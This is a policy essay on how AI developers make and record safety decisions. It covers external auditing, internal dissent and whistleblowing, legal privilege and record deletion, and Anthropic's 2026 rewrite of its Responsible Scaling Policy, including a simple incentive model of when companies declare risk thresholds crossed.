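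Gyges is right that METR cannot stop a launch or demand a document. But a reviewer that can't block a release can still expose rationalisation, as long as it can see the evidence and publish what it finds. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because auditors in the earlier experiment were more lenient when they merely imagined working for the client. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but outsiders can't know what it missed or where it gave the company the benefit of the doubt.

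Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify. An auditor can check whether a developer followed a rule that blocks release at a score of 13 out of 20, but can only offer another opinion on whether a risk is "low". Auditors would therefore be much more useful if developers set their decision rules in advance.

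### Checks by a company's own staff

A company can separate the people who judge a model from those who want to ship it. Anthropic did something like this with its pilot report, which it published with an internal review by another team. US bank regulators gave similar advice in 2011 about the statistical models banks use to measure risk. They wanted people independent of a model's developers and users to challenge it, and warned that this works only if the challengers have the right incentives and enough expertise and influence.

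Safety staff whose bonuses depend on the launch date have an incentive to approve the launch, and a junior team that executives can ignore has too little influence. Completely separating reviewers from developers would exclude useful expertise, because the engineers who built a model often know best how to draw out its abilities. A sensible compromise is for those engineers to help with elicitation while other people interpret the results.

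Recording dissent helps only if the record reaches the person making the decision. The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board, and the official inquiry found that those who made the final decision had not known about the engineers' original advice. An AI developer could avoid this by requiring the chief executive to read and answer written objections before approving a release.

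Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who disagree with a safety decision can file a formal differing opinion. It goes to a panel that includes someone the employee suggested, and the agency must answer in writing. The process is slow, so it suits a dispute over a threshold better than an urgent launch decision. It also creates a dated record of the objection, so nobody has to reconstruct it later.

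Staff may also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on the most serious risks report concerns anonymously, and to update them each month on any investigation. The protection covers catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, so it might not cover an employee who only thinks that the stated reason for a launch was not the real one. In its pilot review, METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no relevant reports of its policy being broken. The lack of reports is mildly reassuring, but staff who feared for their careers would also have stayed silent.

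### Why a company might keep fewer records

Honest records can make a careful company look callous. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi published an experiment in which mock jurors considered a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to impose larger punitive damages if the company had weighed the cost of the improvement against the deaths it would prevent than if it had done no such analysis. An AI developer that writes "we estimated a small chance of catastrophe and decided to proceed" takes the same kind of risk, even if a competitor that estimated nothing was more reckless.

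The risk of lawsuits may lead a large company to keep fewer records. For years, many of Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, Google left automatic deletion on and let employees decide which chats were relevant. In 2023 the judge found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence, and told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt its case. The jury found against Google, though nobody can say how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

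Two other federal judges, in government cases about Google's search and advertising businesses, criticised the deletions but imposed no penalty for them because they had already found against the company on other grounds. A company might conclude that deleting messages is risky but often goes unpunished. Never writing them is safer still, because the duty to preserve evidence generally covers records that exist and does not require people to put their arguments in writing.

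Involving a lawyer is another way to keep discussions private. Communications that seek legal advice are normally privileged, meaning that opponents in court can't demand them. The judge in the advertising case also criticised Google for misusing this privilege. Employees had learned to copy a lawyer into sensitive messages and ask for advice, including in some messages that were really about business.

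In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what people tell a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A developer therefore can't hide a test score by emailing it to its legal department, though it may be able to hide the argument about what the score meant, which a reviewer of its reasoning needs. A company usually loses privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider, so lawyers may try to keep the most revealing discussions away from embedded evaluators. But a company that relies on a privileged document to defend a release usually has to disclose related ones too, so routing everything through lawyers can leave an honest developer unable to prove what it was thinking.

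### Do people become less candid when others may read the record?

Some of the best evidence on how publishing records affects candour comes from the US central bank. Its interest-rate committee recorded its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members did not know that the bank had kept the transcripts. This became public in 1993, and the bank began publishing the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

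Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later studied the same change and also found more conformity, but they found that less experienced members prepared more thoroughly too. They judged that the change did more good than harm. The loss of candour could be greater at a company that expects to be sued, because the central bankers were discussing interest rates rather than their own legal liability.

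The US Supreme Court considered a similar worry in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). The university wanted to keep confidential the reviews used to decide whether academics get permanent posts, arguing that reviewers would otherwise hold back. The Court refused, accepting that some reviewers might become less candid but suggesting that others would support their criticisms with specific examples. AI developers seem to face the same trade-off. A safety engineer who expects outsiders to read a memo may leave out a vague worry, which could be a real loss, but may also explain a firm objection more carefully.

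### Protecting the record or sealing it

One remedy is to protect people who report problems. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the crew of another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. Their airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

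The aviation regulator set up a reporting system the next year, but pilots did not trust the body that could punish them. In 1976 NASA took over the reports. It removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. The system does not protect people who report crimes or accidents. It has received more than two million reports, but we can't know how many pilots would have filed reports without the protection.

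Under a 2005 American law, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to specialist safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those analyses. The patient's original medical record stays available, even if the hospital has sent in a copy. But fear of lawsuits is only one reason staff don't report harm. A 2012 study by the health department's inspector general estimated that hospital staff had reported only 14 percent of the events that harmed patients in its sample, often because they hadn't realised they should.

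A law could give similar protection to AI developers' accounts of near misses and doubts about their own tests. The main drawback is that people harmed by a model might lose their best evidence that the developer was careless. Companies would also be tempted to label ordinary documents as protected analysis. The medical approach suggests that the law should protect a later analysis of what went wrong but still let a court see the original test results, the decision and the reasons given for it, and any written objections to the release.

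Before a release, the developer could also give its drafts, objections and rejected options to an independent custodian. The custodian would keep them sealed for a fixed number of years, or until an agreed event such as a serious accident. A published hash could prove that nobody had changed the file. Staff could write more freely if they knew that competitors and journalists would not read the records soon after they were written, and an investigator could still recover the reasoning later.

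However, a court order may override a promise to keep a file sealed. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them confidential until the speakers died. In 2011 US authorities demanded some of the recordings on behalf of British police investigating a murder, and the courts made the college hand over part of the archive. A custodian of an AI developer's records would need legal protection as well as a contract. It would also hold secrets that thieves would want, and it couldn't tell whether the developer had left out the most awkward messages.

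A sealed file might also do little to improve the decision, because staff may not take much care over a document they expect nobody to open. The custodian could reduce this problem by opening a few files at random each year for a reviewer bound to secrecy. Staff would be somewhat less candid as a result, but developers would have a reason to keep complete files even when nothing goes wrong.

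## Do rules fixed in advance distort the assessment of risk?

A rule fixed in advance can affect what a company concludes about risk. Suppose a developer promises to stop work if a model reaches a certain threshold. The staff who judge whether it has done so know that a "yes" could cost their employer a lot of money. The developer made the promise to guard against motivated reasoning, but the promise also gives staff a strong motive to conclude that the model hasn't reached the threshold.

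The claim that fixed rules distort the assessment of risk is probably the best argument against advance commitments, and it was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic wrote in its first policy, which PC Gamer quotes, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. GovAI compared the old and new policies and found these main differences.

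| | Before | From 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | Anthropic makes no such promise |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | A lower one, for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and a higher one, for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | One, for a model that can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year |
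| Duty at the AI research threshold | At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues the relevant goals in a public roadmap |
| Security against theft by foreign states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public account of risk | Mainly system cards | Also a risk report every three to six months |

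Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and changed what it promised for the future. The old policy started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The roadmap's goals are not binding, but some are specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to find ways round the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027, and reported that it had finished in October 2026 after comparing its automated system with several months of outside findings. The goal had a deadline and a stated comparison, which is more than most capability thresholds have, although Anthropic judged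 the result itself.

The change to the AI research thresholds is harder to defend. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the old definition, under which Anthropic would judge whether a model had reached the lower threshold by its performance on representative tasks.

The new threshold depends on the pace of progress, which Anthropic has to estimate. Anthropic also dropped the lower threshold in the same month that it admitted how subjective its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 against that threshold had become. An outsider could reasonably suspect that Anthropic dropped the threshold because its models were about to cross it.

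Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect. If so, the main idea came well before those results, but we can't tell from his account when anyone decided to drop that threshold.

Anthropic's main public justification was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism. In June the company argued that a pause by one developer would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Karnofsky added a separate argument about how the promise to pause affected Anthropic's judgment.

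### Pressure to find that the threshold is still distant

Karnofsky wrote that the old policy put "distortive pressures" on risk assessment. Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be strong enough in time. He did not think that Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", but he wished it were not in that position.

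His admission that the pressure existed is credible, because it does not flatter his employer. His view that nobody gave in to it is much weaker evidence, since people who rationalise unconsciously would say the same.

The pressure was so strong because Anthropic had no realistic way to meet the requirements. People generally understood the policy to require the company, at the higher thresholds, to protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely.

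Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act, because of what he calls the "grey zone", the period when a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. Anthropic entered it for biological weapons in May 2025 and was still there nine months later. He expects companies to spend a long time there, and thinks one that paused as soon as it entered would look alarmist while its competitors carried on.

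Karnofsky still thinks some commitments are useful. Anthropic had also promised strong protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. This was difficult but possible, and he believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities.

Publishing a report on those safeguards made staff more reluctant to increase the risk, although nothing forbade it. When they considered weakening a filter or exempting a customer from it, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This effect is consistent with Lerner and Tetlock's review.

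Costly rules can also have a benefit, according to METR's policy director, Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*.

If executives can see that poor security might one day delay their next model, they have a reason to hire security staff early. But the prospect of delay also gives the company a reason to avoid finding that a model has reached the threshold at which the safeguards are required. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the company can realistically put those safeguards in place.

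### A small model of the incentive

Suppose a company declares a threshold crossed only when

probability that the model is dangerous × harm the company counts > cost to the company of declaring.

Suppose the harm is 100, in arbitrary units. If declaring means a long pause that costs the company 40, the company will declare only when the probability is above 40 percent. If declaring means adding some safeguards and publishing a report, which costs 5, it will declare when the probability is above 5 percent.

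A company may count less harm than it could cause, because most of the victims would be outside the company. If it counts only half the harm, it would wait for 80 percent under the costly rule and 10 percent under the milder one. A pause can also cost a company a lot of money. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue in August 2026, or more than $5 billion a month, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). A pause would not stop existing sales, but losing even a small share of customers to a competitor would be expensive.

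Waiting until the risk reaches 40 percent before pausing can be reasonable if a pause would do so much damage to everyone that an impartial person might wait too. But when the company announces at 39 percent that its model has not crossed the threshold, readers may wrongly conclude that the danger is remote.

A milder response leads to earlier declarations, but each declaration protects people less. Suppose a pause prevents 90 percent of the expected harm and the milder response prevents 30 percent. Under the graduated rule, the company takes the milder response above 5 percent and pauses above 40 percent. The table shows what each rule would achieve for four models.

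| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected harm | Prevented by the pause rule | Prevented by the milder rule | Prevented by the graduated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 60% | 60 | 54 | 18 | 54 |
| Total | 103 | 54 | 30 | 66 |

The pause rule beats the milder rule only because of the last model. Without that model, the pause rule prevents nothing and the milder rule prevents 12. If Karnofsky is right that the evidence will stay ambiguous for a long time, a promise to pause may achieve little until it becomes clear. But if clear evidence of danger arrives, a company that has replaced its pause with a report has given up most of the protection.

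The model leaves out both the incentive to prepare and the staff who would report a dangerous result regardless of the consequences. In the model, the company also compares the cost with the whole harm, rather than with the part its response would prevent.

Anthropic's behaviour since the rewrite fits the model. On 10 November 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public, the company stated that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen in current ones. In a system card dated the day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. We would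 expect a company to declare a threshold met before any model has clearly reached it when declaring has little downside.

This is not a clean test, though. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors. Anthropic had also changed the threshold again by August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) included a section on the new version. And OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical even though its framework called for a halt. The model would predict that announcement only if OpenAI was already fairly sure of the danger or expected the halt to be short.

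### A promise that the company can withdraw

Critics drew the opposite lesson from Karnofsky's account. They argued that staff were bound to feel pressure once keeping the promise might require a sacrifice, because the promise was made for that situation. If a company removes a rule because the pressure has become uncomfortable, the rule will apply only when it isn't needed. On this view, a commitment is only a statement of intent if the company can revise it as soon as it becomes a constraint.

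Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. But Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way. Others objected that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, and who had relied on it.

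The complaint about reliance, like the ruling in *Ermakov*, does not depend on anyone's motives. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause has a grievance even if dropping the promise was wise.

Several critics still gave the company credit for announcing the change openly instead of quietly altering the rule just before a release. Karnofsky had argued that waiting until the last moment would send a worse signal. The rewrite compares well in this respect with the security change of May 2025.

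GovAI reacted badly at first to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but then became more positive. Its researchers considered three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use an exit clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. The researchers preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

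They also worried that other developers would copy the weaker promises but not the risk reports, and pointed out that Anthropic still judges its own progress. They suggested smaller promises it could have kept, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Replacing an unrealistic commitment with smaller ones seems better than having almost no commitments.

GovAI also argued that if competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since done so. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for several serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

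The argument resumed in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode included the rewrite in a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). For example, Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company much of its lead.

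Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further in November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. These delays count against the prediction that a company without a binding promise will never hold back. The Mythos delay is especially striking because Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer mentioned cyberattacks for most of the delay.

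But Anthropic's leaders chose both delays. Critics worried about a case where a pause is necessary and the leaders don't want one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This may be sincere, but it makes stopping depend on the company's own beliefs, which motivated reasoning can distort.

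### Separating the finding from its cost

A company can reduce the distortion by letting outside reviewers or independent staff, who do not bear the cost, decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a good test because a company can easily grant a veto it never expects anyone to use.

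Assessors who lose nothing by declaring the threshold crossed can make the opposite mistake. In the model, they would do so at any probability above zero. They therefore need a fixed standard, such as declaring it crossed whenever the probability exceeds 10 percent. Alternatively, they could publish the probability and leave executives to choose and defend a response. Readers would then see the 39 percent, rather than only learning that the AI model had not crossed the threshold.

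Graduated responses help because the first step is small enough to take while the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 worked roughly like this. But a developer may take the first step and stay there, treating permanent uncertainty as a reason never to go further. A time limit could prevent this, for example by requiring a developer that still can't rule out the danger after six months to move up a step.

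Making safeguards cheaper would also help. Painter mentions that an AI company with 30 employees might have to halt its research and put everyone to work on security to meet a demanding standard. If the company could buy most of that security ready-made, it would have much less reason to avoid declaring that the threshold had been crossed.

### Writing the exit in advance

An exit clause states when a company may stop following its own rule. GovAI traces how Anthropic's clause changed across versions of its policy. The first version was narrow and covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The company later broadened the clause to cover any competitor that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic then lowered its own safeguards, it would have to make a serious effort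 to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

Anthropic dropped the commitment in a rewrite instead of using this clause. Karnofsky feared that invoking the clause in the grey zone would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could scrap inconvenient promises. But those companies could learn much the same from the rewrite. A company that invokes an exit clause at least has to admit that its rule applies, as a US agency does when it asks for a waiver.

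The old clause was also vague. Painter asked in 2025 what would count as pushing for government action, and whether a company should have to tell the public exactly why the risk had become so high. A better clause would settle such questions in advance. For instance, it might let a developer continue for 90 days if independent testers confirm that a competitor's model already has the same dangerous ability. The developer would have to publish its reasons within two days, and the original rule would automatically apply again after the 90 days.

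Companies could also write down when they would pause, even if they were not ready to promise to do so. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances that he thinks would call for one company to pause, but he has little confidence that he could turn them into a firm rule. He could put a hash of the document in a public log. This would not bind Anthropic, but if he published the document after a crisis, outsiders could check whether he had changed his mind about when a company should pause.

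### Giving notice before weakening a rule

A notice period lets a company weaken its rules, but only after a delay. The company might promise that any weaker rule will take effect only 90 days after publication and will not apply to models it has already started testing. It could still strengthen its rules immediately.

If Anthropic had promised three months' notice of changes to its safety policy, its February 2026 rewrite would have taken effect on 25 May. Staff and outsiders would have had time to object, and the old thresholds would have applied to any model the company tested in the meantime. The narrower security standard of May 2025 would not have taken effect in time to apply to Claude Opus 4.

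Notice would also make a changing policy easier to follow. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy after the February rewrite, the last effective on 8 July. Some of the changes may have made it stricter, but anyone trying to hold the company to its commitments had to keep track of five versions in less than five months.

The main drawback of a notice period is that a company has to follow a bad rule for longer. Karnofsky thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work every day, and staff would have had the same reasons to avoid declaring that a threshold had been crossed during the notice period. If a rule became dangerous to follow, the company would need an exit clause to set it aside sooner.

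Someone would also have to decide which changes count as weakening. This could be difficult. When Anthropic changed its AI research thresholds, for example, it replaced two definitions with one that measures something different. The safest approach is to treat every new definition as weaker unless an outside reviewer disagrees. A developer that wanted more flexibility would then have to ask for it before it knew which of its models would benefit.
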